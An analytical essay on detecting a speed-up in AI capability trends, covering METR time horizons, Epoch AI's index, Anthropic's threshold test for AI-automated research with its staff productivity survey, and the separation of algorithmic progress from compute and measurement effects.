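METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. It put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, less than half the long-run figure of 196. Even so, METR described the growth it had measured during 2025 as consistent with historical trends. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post from early 2026, describes a forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and the forecaster added only a few more because it was unclear whether the faster trend was real.

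The most thorough test came on 16 April 2026, when Epoch AI compared eight curves on four measures of capability: its general index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems. The curves were a straight line, a line with one bend, two separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and five curves that keep getting steeper.

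Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earliest models only, used it to predict the scores of models up to six months ahead, then added one more model and repeated the process. It tested predictions because a flexible curve can fit past scores closely and still predict badly. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of an acceleration, and WeirdML showed none. Across those three, the two separate lines predicted best overall, and they implied a jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by faster growth. Several of the steepening curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the new rate precisely.

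| Published | Measure | Rate before | Rate after | Ratio | Months since April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Time horizon | Doubling in 7 months | Perhaps 4 months | 1.75 | 11 |
| November 2025 | *Rosetta Stone* scale | 0.35 units per year | 0.69 units per year | 1.95 | 19 |
| December 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 8.3 points per year | 15.5 points per year | 1.85 | 20 |
| January 2026 | Time horizon, new tasks | Doubling in 196 days | 89 days | 2.2 | 21 |
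| April 2026 | Three measures together | Non-reasoning models | Reasoning models | 2 to 3 | 24 |

The "before" figures for the time horizon cover the whole period since 2019, including the faster part, so those two ratios are probably too low.

### How the lag compares with the calculated waits

The first hint of the 2024 acceleration appeared after 11 months, and a firm finding took 19 to 24 months, depending on the standard of evidence. The basic formula gives a much shorter wait. The index sped up by 7.1 points per year, about seven models a year set records, and the scatter around the recent trend is about 1.2 points. With those figures, a test for a change at a known date should have an 80% chance of detecting it after five months, or after eight if the test allows for a jump.

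The next table shows how Epoch AI's December fit would have looked at earlier dates. It uses Epoch AI's published scores for only the models released by each date, and keeps the break at 8 April 2024. The F statistic compares the fit of two lines with that of one, as in the Chow test.

| Latest model included | Months since the break | Records since the break | Slope ratio | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
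| o1, December 2024 | 8 | 5 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| o3, April 2025 | 12 | 7 | 2.1 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 16 | 9 | 2.0 | 8.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 19 | 11 | 1.9 | 10.0 |

At a false alarm rate of 5%, a monitor who had suspected April 2024 from the start needs F to exceed about 3.3, which it did in April 2025, after 12 months. A monitor who had to search for the date needs an F of about 9, which the data reached between August and November 2025, after 16 to 19 months. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the threshold for the search is 12.2, which F had not reached by the end of the year. These thresholds are rough with so few models, but they suggest that the two findings of late 2025 appeared roughly as early as the index could support them.

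Most of the gap between five months and 12 months arises because the formula treats the old trend as known. The trend was hard to estimate because only six models set records between December 2021 and the break, and their scores were erratic. Two of them, Gopher and GLaM, came out five days apart, but their scores differ by five points.

The slope ratio fell as the evidence for an acceleration grew. Anyone who reported an acceleration whenever the ratio exceeded 2 would have done so in December 2024, based on five models, and withdrawn the report by November 2025, even though F was by then four times as large. Something similar happened to Ho and colleagues, whose ratio of 1.95 fell just short of their threshold.

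A real monitor could not have done even this well, because these scores did not exist at the time. The scale depends on GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, and the date of the break comes from data that ran to the end of that year. The tools were also new, since METR introduced the time horizon in the paper that gave the first hint of the acceleration, and Ho and colleagues published the index's method in the paper that reported the break. Monitors now have both tools, so the next change of this size should take less time to recognise.

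But this change was large, and smaller ones would take longer to recognise. At the *Rosetta Stone* paper's average value for extra compute, 7.1 points per year equals about 2.6 doublings of effective compute, well above the 1.5 that a doubling of algorithmic progress would add in the main example. The index also moved well above its old trend in the time it took to recognise the change. By December 2025 the gap was 12 points, as much as the index would have gained in 17 months at the old rate.

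### One bend, or a jump and a steeper slope

Epoch AI links the April 2024 change to reasoning models, but the first of them came out in September. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the same puzzle about time horizons, where the faster trend seems to start in February or March 2024 and includes several models without built-in reasoning.

Part of the answer is that Epoch AI's December analysis forced its two lines to meet. If capabilities jumped in September 2024, a fit of this kind puts the bend too early, because the steeper line has to start low enough to join the old one. The analysis could therefore give an April date even if nothing changed in April. In September 2026, Epoch AI published separate trends, rising by 14 points per year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. When o1-preview came out, the reasoning trend was already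 4.7 points higher, which is about nine months of progress at the old rate. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in early February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model existed.

Non-reasoning models were also improving quickly, which a jump does not explain. In the same data, their record rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11 points over the next year, to GPT-4.5. The average of 6 points per year combines a year of almost no progress with a year at close to the new pace.

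Progress may have sped up before reasoning models. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have been so far ahead of its time that everyone else needed a year to catch up, in which case the slow year reflects one exceptional model rather than a slow trend. The public scores can't settle this, because the answer depends so much on GPT-4's score.

The measured lag depends on the starting date. With September 2024 as the start, the first hint came after six months and Epoch AI's April 2026 report came after 19 months. The interval for the break date puts the April report 20 to 37 months after the break.

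### Mathematics, coding and shared tests

The three measures that sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics. Epoch AI notes in its April report that a computer can check answers in these fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, a method that trains models by rewarding success. Tasks whose answers are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

WeirdML seems to support this, since a single straight line fitted its scores best. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not concentrated their recent training on conditions like these. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Suppose six models a year set records and the true rise was 8 points per year, as on the general index. If models scattered around the trend by more than about 2.3 points, the old slope would be too uncertain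 for a test with a 5% false alarm rate to reach 80% power, however long the monitor waited. WeirdML is therefore only weak evidence that this capability did not speed up, though it is a reason not to assume that every capability did.

The agreement between the other measures is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the measures overlap. Epoch AI's index uses the same method as Ho and colleagues and much of the same data, so their two findings are barely independent. The mathematics index and the general index share benchmarks such as FrontierMath.

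METR uses its own tasks, which makes the time horizon better corroboration. But it tests the same models, and both measures could share a flaw. METR combines a set of very short software tasks with sets of much longer ones. If the longer tasks distinguish more sharply between models of similar ability, the trend will steepen when models move from the short tasks to the long ones, even if the models improve steadily. The general index could steepen for a similar reason if harder reasoning benchmarks came into use at about the same time.

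The new task set in METR's January update lowered the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. Mainly because of these changes, the growth rate since 2023 rose from 2.2 doublings per year to 2.8. METR attributes the difference to tasks drawn from a slightly different range of difficulty. The growth rate since 2024 also rose, from 3.4 doublings per year to 4.1. It is faster than the long-run trend on both sets, by a factor of 1.8 on the old one and 2.2 on the new one, so the choice of tasks seems to affect the size of the acceleration more than whether there was one. This is only a weak test, though, because the two sets overlap heavily.

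In December 2025, Epoch AI fitted a break to METR's data and found a 40% acceleration in October 2024. This was six months later than the acceleration on Epoch's own index and less than half as large. The uncertainty intervals are wide enough that the two results are compatible, but they don't confirm each other in any detail.

### The case for a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, drew the opposite conclusion from METR's data. They fitted a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, to the time horizons of 15 leading models. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow down, was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

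They also proposed a model in which a base model's ability and its reasoning ability each follow a sigmoid and are multiplied together. Under this model, base models were levelling off when reasoning arrived, and reasoning kept overall ability growing. The inflection points were November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. The model stays close to METR's exponential trend until about July 2026, then flattens.

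Later models soon contradicted the simple sigmoid. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The best models in mid-2025 had horizons of one and a half to two hours, so an inflection then would put the ceiling at three to four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which came out days after the last model in the fit, had an estimated horizon of nearly five hours, although the interval around that estimate included two hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer written soon afterwards, concludes that this result, though noisy, seems to invalidate a recent argument against exponential growth.

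The simple curve probably failed because of how Ge and colleagues fitted it. They minimised errors in the horizon itself rather than in its logarithm, so a 10% error counts a hundred times as much for a model with a two-hour horizon as for one with a 12-minute horizon. The last few models therefore largely determine the curve's shape. They acknowledge that this makes their fit not directly comparable with METR's, and that they could test their curves only on the data used to fit them. They offered the plateau as a plausible alternative rather than a forecast.

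The two-part model is harder to judge, because it predicted the same results as METR's trend until July 2026. Time horizons provide little evidence about the months since then, because METR's tasks have become too easy for the best models. On Epoch AI's index, progress had not flattened by mid-September.

### Has there been a further break?

The faster trend on the index has been close to a straight line. A line fitted to the 13 reasoning models that set records up to June 2026 predicted that a new record-setter in mid-September would score 165.8, with a 90% interval of 162.5 to 171.5. On 16 September, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 166.

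A month earlier, the same trend had looked as if it might be slowing. Claude Fable 5 had held the record of 162.5 since June, and strong models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 came out in July without beating it. By mid-August the record was two points below the trend line, still well within the interval. One release then closed the gap.

GPT-6 Astra's score also limits how early a further acceleration could have begun. If the rate of progress on the index had doubled again in mid-June, the trend would have reached about 169 by mid-September, and Astra's 166 would be near the bottom of the corresponding 90% interval. An earlier doubling is even less likely. The score is only weak evidence for or against a smaller acceleration, or one that began in the summer.

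In April, Epoch AI left open whether progress had sped up once or was still accelerating, because curves that keep getting steeper predicted almost as well as two straight lines. The straight line since late 2024 is some evidence for a single speed-up, since under continued acceleration the index should by now be rising above that line. Neither the April nor the September analysis reports a second break.

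Epoch AI has since switched the index to a new statistical method, which gives better-justified margins of error. *Our latest work* lists the change on 4 November. By 17 November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index. The old trend would put a new record at about 169 in early December, but the earlier scores need to be re-estimated by the new method before these models are compared with that trend, because a change in method could otherwise look like a change in progress.

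METR's data are less informative. Globaia, a site that charts AI trends, reports that the longest time horizon was about 17 hours in April 2026 and notes that METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable. If the horizon had doubled every 89 days from Opus 4.5's level, it would have reached about 16 hours by then, so this result fits the faster pace of 2024 without any further acceleration. At the old doubling time of 196 days, it would have reached only about nine hours.

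METR's margins of error are also widest for the best models. Its current set has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. Even for Opus 4.5, the 95% interval ran from under three hours to 12 hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts new results, says that METR may measure some models late or not at all. If time horizons had begun to grow faster again in the summer of 2026, this test could easily have missed it.

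That spring, some observers thought Anthropic's Mythos Preview marked a further break in the trend. *Over eight months of progress in two* examines the model's lead over the earlier trend on Anthropic's own version of the index, and suggests the model may simply have used an unusually large amount of compute. If so, later models would fall back to a slower pace, though perhaps still above the old trend. Globaia also reports METR's November estimate that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, but this estimate relies on the company's own scores, including scores for unreleased models.

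## Anthropic's test for acceleration in its own models

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it also published its own test of whether the model had broken the trend, in the model's *System Card* (2026). A developer might detect an acceleration sooner than outsiders because it has early access to its own models and data that outsiders lack, such as internal benchmarks.

### The threshold and the method

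Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling the pace. Only acceleration caused by AI counts, because Anthropic wants to detect the early stages of a self-reinforcing loop.

Anthropic used to rule out AI-driven acceleration with a set of automated research tasks, but recent models score above the human thresholds on nearly all of them. It now looks first at the overall pace of improvement, and reasons that if capabilities are not accelerating at all, AI can't be accelerating them. This reasoning can fail, because AI could be offsetting a slowdown from some other cause, such as ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes internal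 use of recent models as a key factor in maintaining the current rate. A straight trend can show that the pace of progress has not doubled, but AI may still contribute a lot to that pace.

To measure the pace of progress, Anthropic built the Anthropic ECI (AECI), its own version of Epoch AI's index. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Only a few models and benchmarks link the internal scores to the public ones, so AECI scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

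The test uses only the Anthropic models that beat every earlier Anthropic model. It fits a two-piece line to their scores and divides the later slope by the earlier one, much as Ho and colleagues did. Anthropic repeats this with the break at each of the three models before the newest in turn.

To estimate error bars, Anthropic refits the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. Unless Anthropic corrected for the overlap between these samples, the error bars are probably too narrow, because each refit keeps most of the original data. For a simple average of independent benchmarks, the standard deviation across refits would be √(0.2/0.8), or half, of the true standard error. The index is not a simple average, so the exact factor may differ.

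Anthropic also ran a walk-forward check, refitting the index at each past release date with only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break when it first appears. This is a sensible way to look for false alarms, but the card gives no figures. The check could not have measured a false alarm rate precisely, because there were only eight frontier models before Mythos Preview.

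### Why one model gave ratios from 1.86 to 4.3

Anthropic reported a slope ratio of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which model release is used as the break. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the slope rises from 15.5 points per year to 28.8. With the break at Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4.

An invented example shows where this range comes from. Suppose the old trend rises by g = 14 points per year and a new model scores J = 6 points above it. If the break was T years earlier and the models at the break were on the trend, the index has gained gT + J points since then. The slope ratio is therefore

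(gT + J)/(gT) = 1 + J/(gT)

The table shows the ratio for different break dates, and for a model that scores 3 points lower or higher.

| Break before the new model | 3 points above the trend | 6 points above | 9 points above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2.3 | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| 5 months | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 12 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

Moving the break from five months before the model to two months before it raises the ratio from 2.0 to 3.6 on the same data. An error of 3 points in the model's score would change the ratio almost as much. Anthropic later gave roughly that margin for Mythos Preview's score (158.9, with a 95% interval of 156.2 to 162.8).

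Distinguishing a jump from a faster rate requires data from later models. After a jump, J stays the same while T grows, so the ratio falls towards 1. If the rate doubles and stays doubled, J keeps growing and the ratio tends towards 2.

Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the change would continue, and that its greatest uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks. Most of its benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, which made the score less precise.

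### Did AI cause the bend?

Anthropic accepted that its models' capabilities had begun to improve faster, but gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace of progress. The most direct is that the people behind the advances told the company in interviews that they had made them without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic did not publish the details because the research is sensitive, though it shared some with external reviewers.

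Outsiders cannot verify the interviews. The interviews also cover only the gains that Anthropic could identify, and people may not notice a diffuse effect. If AI models helped staff run hundreds of experiments slightly faster, a human idea could have produced gains months earlier without anyone crediting AI.

Anthropic also argues that the measurement covers past progress, while the threshold concerns future progress. Only earlier models could have sped up work on Mythos Preview, so even a bend caused by AI would be evidence about those models. But this argument doesn't address whether AI caused the bend, and it is not reassuring. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, calls it backward, because if weaker models had already produced a large acceleration, a stronger one should produce an even larger one.

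In the first weeks of internal use, staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. When Anthropic followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than staff had first thought, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified. This is useful evidence against an acceleration caused by a few spectacular AI discoveries, but Anthropic acknowledges that it checked only positive claims, so it could not have found contributions that staff had overlooked. A doubling of the rate of progress could also come from many small time savings.

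### From productivity to progress

The remaining argument uses a survey in which technical staff estimated how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than they would be with no AI. The geometric mean of their estimates was about fourfold. Anthropic argues that a gain of this size less than doubles the pace of progress, because compute also limits research. It estimates that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain of about 40-fold.

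That estimate implies that progress depends only weakly on labour. If the pace of progress is proportional to productivity raised to the power e, a 40-fold productivity gain doubles the pace only if e = ln 2/ln 40, or about 0.19. A fourfold gain then multiplies the pace by 4^0.19, or about 1.3.

Greenblatt gives labour much more weight, and puts the speed-up in algorithmic progress at

L^0.55 × C^0.45

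where L is the factor by which staff work faster and C is the factor by which compute for experiments grows. With L = 4 and no extra compute, algorithmic progress runs about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs. Overall progress then runs at 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75 times the old pace.

The exponent is uncertain, and Greenblatt considers values of 0.3 and 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible. The table shows the same calculation for all three values.

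| Exponent on labour | Algorithmic progress if L = 4 | Overall progress if L = 4 | L needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 times | 1.3 times | 21 |
| 0.55 | 2.1 times | 1.8 times | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.6 times | 2.1 times | 3.7 |

With the highest exponent, a true fourfold gain would already put Anthropic past its threshold. With the middle exponent, overall progress would fall just short of doubling, but algorithmic progress would have more than doubled. Even with the lowest exponent, reaching the threshold would take only about half the gain that Anthropic's estimate implies.

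However, it's doubtful that the gain was fourfold in the sense the formula requires. L is the factor by which everyone would have to speed up, in every part of their work, to make up for losing AI. Staff may instead have meant that their current tasks would take four times as long without AI, and they wouldn't have bothered with some of those tasks otherwise. Greenblatt's best guess, with low confidence, is that L is about 1.55, which would speed up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.2.

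The survey was also informal. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.7 described it as an opt-in Slack poll with 130 responses. Zvi points out in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that the poll was about Mythos Preview, even though that card reports the results. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suspects that the heaviest users of AI were the most likely to reply, and cites a METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI had sped them up.

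A survey about Mythos Preview can't explain a bend that happened while Anthropic was building it, so Todd uses the earlier survey on Opus 4.6, in which staff reported a median gain of 2 times. That gain would make overall progress about 1.3 times as fast with Greenblatt's middle exponent, and 1.4 times as fast with the highest. Both are well below the lowest slope ratio of 1.86. The old trend must also have included some help from earlier models, so the change due to AI should be smaller still. This argument is stronger than most of Anthropic's, and it doesn't depend on confidential interviews.

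### A larger training run, or catching up

Todd considers two explanations the most plausible if AI did not cause most of the bend. One is an unusually large training run. Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use, which suggests it is about five times larger. If a point on Anthropic's index is worth about the same as a point on Epoch AI's, a run with roughly four times as much compute as the trend implied would explain the whole 5.8-point jump without any improvement in algorithms.

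The jump could also be due to chance, or some of it might only have closed a gap with rivals, since Anthropic's models had lagged on the index. One outside estimate converts Mythos Preview's score to Epoch AI's scale and places the model roughly on the industry-wide trend, but the estimate isn't independent evidence because it starts from Anthropic's own score. Todd also suspects that Anthropic's index gives more weight to coding and long autonomous tasks, where Mythos Preview seemed furthest ahead.

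Todd does not rule out that models are learning general skills that help with tasks of any length, which could make progress on these benchmarks keep accelerating, or that AI has sped up Anthropic's research far more than the surveys suggest.

### The later models

Later models provide a better test of whether the change lasted. Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported that Opus 4.7 was the weaker model. The old trend on Anthropic's index rose by 13.6 points per year. Opus 4.7 was about 1 point above that trend, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview.

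This only weakly supports the inference some observers drew from it, that progress had not accelerated. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview widely inside the company only since 24 February, so the model had little time to speed up work on Opus 4.7. The next model, Opus 4.8, scored 155.5, but Anthropic based that estimate on only 11 evaluations. Neither model advanced the frontier, so the slope ratio stayed the same.

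Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which came out in June, are the same model with different safeguards. Their *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a score of 161.3. Anthropic concluded that the model lay on the old trend line, shifted up by the earlier jump, and that this was inconsistent with an acceleration in which gains compound. But a one-time doubling of the rate in April would have raised the score by only about 2.3 points, which is too little to detect with one model and a margin of about 4 points.

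The table adds the models from July and September. Anthropic re-estimates the whole index for each card, so only scores from the same estimate are comparable. The first two scores come from the June card, and Opus 5's first score comes from its own card.

| Model | Announced | Score in June or July | Score in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | 158.9 | – |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June | 161.3 | 159.5 |
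| Opus 5 | 24 July | 162.1 | 160.7 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | – | 162.0 |

The June figures show a gain of 2.4 points from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5, and the September figures show a gain of 2.5 points from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, for a total of 4.9 points in just under five months. The old trend predicts 5.5 points over that period, and a doubled rate predicts about 11.

This pattern fits a jump much better than a lasting doubling. Anthropic reached the same conclusion in September, describing the jump as a "one-time event" that raised the whole trend line.

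How firmly the data rule out a doubling depends on the noise. If models scatter around the trend by 1.2 points, as they do on Epoch AI's index, the standard error of the combined gain is about 1.7 points, and a doubling is very unlikely. The margins Anthropic gives for individual models imply errors about twice as large, although the models probably share much of that error. A smaller lasting acceleration would be hard to rule out with either error size. With about four frontier models per year and a scatter of 1.2 to 2 points, the basic formula implies that detecting a doubling of this trend takes six to nine months if a jump is possible, and less than five months had passed by 1 September.

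Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports that it was the first model in its class to score above the old trend. Opus 4.7 had been about 1 point above that trend in April, and three months later Opus 5 was about 5 points above it. Within this class alone, the index rose at about twice the old rate. Anthropic called the picture "not conclusive" and did not interpret it as a further change in slope. Opus 5's score also counts against the idea that the jump came entirely from the size of one exceptional model, unless Opus 5 was unusually large too.

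### Changes to the test

Anthropic kept a doubling as its criterion but changed how it applied the test. The April card gives slope ratios for three break dates. The later cards compare new models with the line fitted before Mythos Preview and report no new ratios, though Anthropic wrote in June that Mythos 5 entered the analysis as a new frontier point.

The rule for choosing frontier models also became less clear. Anthropic treated Opus 5 as a non-frontier model even though it had the highest score so far, because its lead over Mythos 5 was well within the margin of error. But in September, Anthropic called Opus 5 its previous frontier. With so few models, including or excluding one can change the ratio a lot, so a fixed rule would make the test more convincing.

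By June, Anthropic was also asking whether AI had caused a "sustained" doubling. That requirement is reasonable, but a sustained doubling takes longer to establish, which is a drawback for a threshold meant to give early warning.

In each card, Anthropic gives its own judgement more weight than the index or any other factor. That judgement, based on using the model every day, is that the model can't replace research staff. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the September card, says Anthropic's evaluations of automated research have drifted from formal tests to "vibe checks". Anthropic also uses internal measures of how much AI speeds up its research, but publishes few of them.

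The September card still found no sustained doubling due to AI. But Anthropic noted that it had reported early signs of potential acceleration in its August risk report, and that its indicators lag, which would make a very recent acceleration difficult to measure. The index has the same problem. If the pace had doubled on 1 July, the trend would have been only about 2 points higher by 1 September, well within the error bars of any one model.

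Anthropic declared the threshold met in November, the month it released Claude Fable 5.2. Zinner reported that the company based this decision partly on its overall rate of progress, although it had argued in April that the overall pace alone could not show that AI was responsible. It also relied on its expectations for future models. These address its complaint that the slope ratio measures only past progress, but outsiders can't check them against published scores.

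## Telling faster algorithms from more compute and changed measurement

Measured capabilities can improve faster without any speed-up in algorithmic progress. Developers may be using more compute than outsiders realise, or the benchmarks may have begun to measure something different. Collecting more data of the same kind narrows the margin of error in the estimated rate of algorithmic progress, but doesn't correct the bias from either source.

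### Splitting capability growth

If capability follows the line C = k log F + b, then each year

growth of C = k × (growth of log F) + growth of b

and only the last term is algorithmic progress. In the *Rosetta Stone* data, Ho and colleagues found that the leading models gained 0.55 units of capability per year, of which b contributed about 0.30. The other 0.25 is what training compute would add if k is 0.168 and compute grows 4.5-fold per year.

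The next table splits the 2024 acceleration in this way. Capability growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units per year at the break. The table is based on an assumed fivefold annual growth in compute before the break, the rate that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives for the most compute-intensive models. Outsiders don't know how fast total compute grew afterwards, so the table shows results for four possible rates.

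| Period | Growth of compute per year | Units from compute | Units from algorithms | Algorithmic progress, in doublings per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the break | 5-fold | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.7 |
| After, compute slows | 2-fold | 0.12 | 0.57 | 4.9 |
| After, compute unchanged | 5-fold | 0.27 | 0.42 | 3.6 |
| After, compute speeds up | 15-fold | 0.45 | 0.23 | 2.0 |
| After, compute explains everything | 37-fold | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.7 |

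If compute kept growing at its old pace, algorithmic progress became about five times as fast. Compute could explain the whole change only if, when GPT-5 came out 16 months after the break, developers had about 14 times as much as the old trend implied. That is unlikely, but compute growth of 15-fold per year would explain more than half of the change.

Overestimating the growth in training compute would instead hide an acceleration. In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho writes that capabilities improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute. If so, the row with twofold growth is more accurate, and algorithmic progress sped up by more than one would infer from the capability scores.

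The fivefold speed-up is unreliable because subtracting the contribution of compute leaves so little of the earlier growth for algorithms. With a k of 0.12, the speed-up is threefold, and with 0.20 it is twelvefold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a higher value for compute, equivalent to about 4.5 points on Epoch AI's index per doubling, compared with about 2.8 for the *Rosetta Stone* average. If compute grew fivefold a year, it alone would then have added 10.5 points per year before the break, when the index rose by only 8.3. That would mean algorithms were getting worse, so either the 4.5-point value is too high or the leading models' compute was growing more slowly.

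### Compute outside the final training run

Most public compute estimates cover only the final training run, and mainly its first stage, pretraining, so a rising share of post-training compute can be mistaken for faster algorithmic progress. Suppose post-training compute rises from 2% of pretraining compute to 50% after one year and 200% after two. A monitor who counts only pretraining understates total compute by factors of 1.02, 1.5 and 3. If both kinds of compute are equally useful, this error adds about 0.6 doublings to measured algorithmic progress over the first year and 1.0 over the second.

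The error in the rate disappears once post-training stops growing faster than pretraining, although the compute figures are still too low by a factor of 3. But two years of that error can produce a false finding of acceleration in a statistical test.

Distillation causes a similar error because the student model benefits from compute spent on the teacher. Ho's Epoch AI essay gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Counting only the student's compute gives an apparent efficiency gain of about 33-fold, or five doublings. Synthetic data, which one model generates to train another, can have the same effect.

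Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate for this reason, but outsiders can't always tell which models were distilled. For example, Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5.

A single wrong compute figure can also change the split a lot. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) relates the scores of 809 non-reasoning models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, to their training compute, release period and developer. The scores are from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and are measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. The paper finds that ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to a model's log-odds.

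The score rose by 2.5 between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the best models at the start and end of the data. Compute contributed 2.9, progress shared by all developers 0.7, and differences between developers 0.3. The remaining −1.3 means GPT-4.5 scored lower than its compute, date and developer would predict.

However, the compute figure for GPT-4.5 is a third-party estimate that Mertens and colleagues describe as very uncertain. If it is ten times too high, compute contributed only 2.1 and the shortfall shrinks from 1.3 to 0.5, a change larger than the whole contribution of shared algorithmic progress. Mertens and colleagues got similar overall results without the models whose compute came from this source, but someone monitoring the frontier can't leave out the largest models.

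### Developers choose how much compute to use

Even with exact compute figures, comparing developers' models is not a controlled experiment, because they decide how much compute and data to use partly based on how good their algorithms are. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) analyzes how this affects the 2024 estimate for language models.

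That estimate assumes that all developers are equally good. Whitfill instead includes a hidden term for how much better or worse each developer's algorithms are than that year's average. If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most data, the regression attributes part of their advantage to the data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If they use less data than others, it overestimates algorithmic progress.

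Whitfill proves that in large samples the error in the estimated rate has the opposite sign to the correlation between dataset size and hidden quality. The proof assumes that datasets have grown over time, that more data helps, that algorithms have improved, and that the correlation is not too strongly negative. For simplicity it covers only data, but the same argument applies to model size. Adding more models to the sample doesn't remove the error.

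To see how large the error could be, Whitfill simulated losses for the dataset sizes and dates of the real models, running 1,000 simulations for each correlation. In every simulation, algorithms improved data efficiency by 45% per year. The estimated rate was 16.5% per year at a correlation of 0.5 and 93% at −0.5.

A shift in the correlation from 0 to −0.5 between two periods would therefore look like a doubling of the rate, and a shift from 0.5 to −0.5 like a rise of more than fivefold. Whitfill warns against taking these sizes too seriously, because they depend on how much developers differ, which nobody has measured well.

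The correlation between dataset size and algorithm quality could be positive or negative. A company with good data engineers may have both large datasets and good algorithms. But a company with much better algorithms can release the leading model without using much data, while a weaker rival tries to make up the difference with scale. Earlier controlled experiments put the exponent on data at about 0.37, but the 2024 estimate put it at about 0.04, which might mean that the correlation is negative. Whitfill's suggestion of a ninefold overstatement rests on this gap, but it is only a first-pass argument, since the two results could differ for many other reasons. Mertens and colleagues also found that developers of larger models tended to be less efficient, but the relationship was not statistically significant.

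The correlation could well have changed around 2024. If more developers began compensating for weaker algorithms with enormous training runs, as critics say Meta and xAI did, it shifted in the direction that looks like an acceleration. If investors instead began giving the most chip funding to the companies with the best algorithms, it shifted the other way and could have hidden a real acceleration.

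Even a constant correlation doesn't cancel completely when a monitor compares two periods. Whitfill's formula for the error can be rearranged as

estimated rate + s = m × (true rate + s)

where s is the yearly growth in the logarithm of dataset size. The multiplier m is 1 if there is no correlation, below 1 if it is positive and above 1 if it is negative. The simulation's results imply an s of about 0.95, which is growth of 2.6-fold per year, and an m of about 1.34 at a correlation of −0.5. If datasets began to grow 6.7-fold per year instead, the estimated rate would rise from 93% to about 126%, although neither the algorithms' rate of progress nor the correlation had changed.

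The *Rosetta Stone* paper avoids part of this problem because it estimates k from models that share a recipe. But developers still choose which recipes to scale up, and that choice affects which models reach the frontier.

### Gains that grow with compute

Splitting growth into compute and algorithms also assumes that an innovation saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that better algorithms and more compute are interchangeable only under this condition. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggest that the most important innovations don't meet it.

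The researchers first took a small modern Transformer and replaced its components with older ones, one at a time. They measured how much more compute each version needed to reach the same loss. The largest gains were just under twofold, and most were much smaller. The gains also overlapped. The separate estimates for four components multiply to 3.4, but a Transformer without any of the four needed only 1.3 times as much compute.

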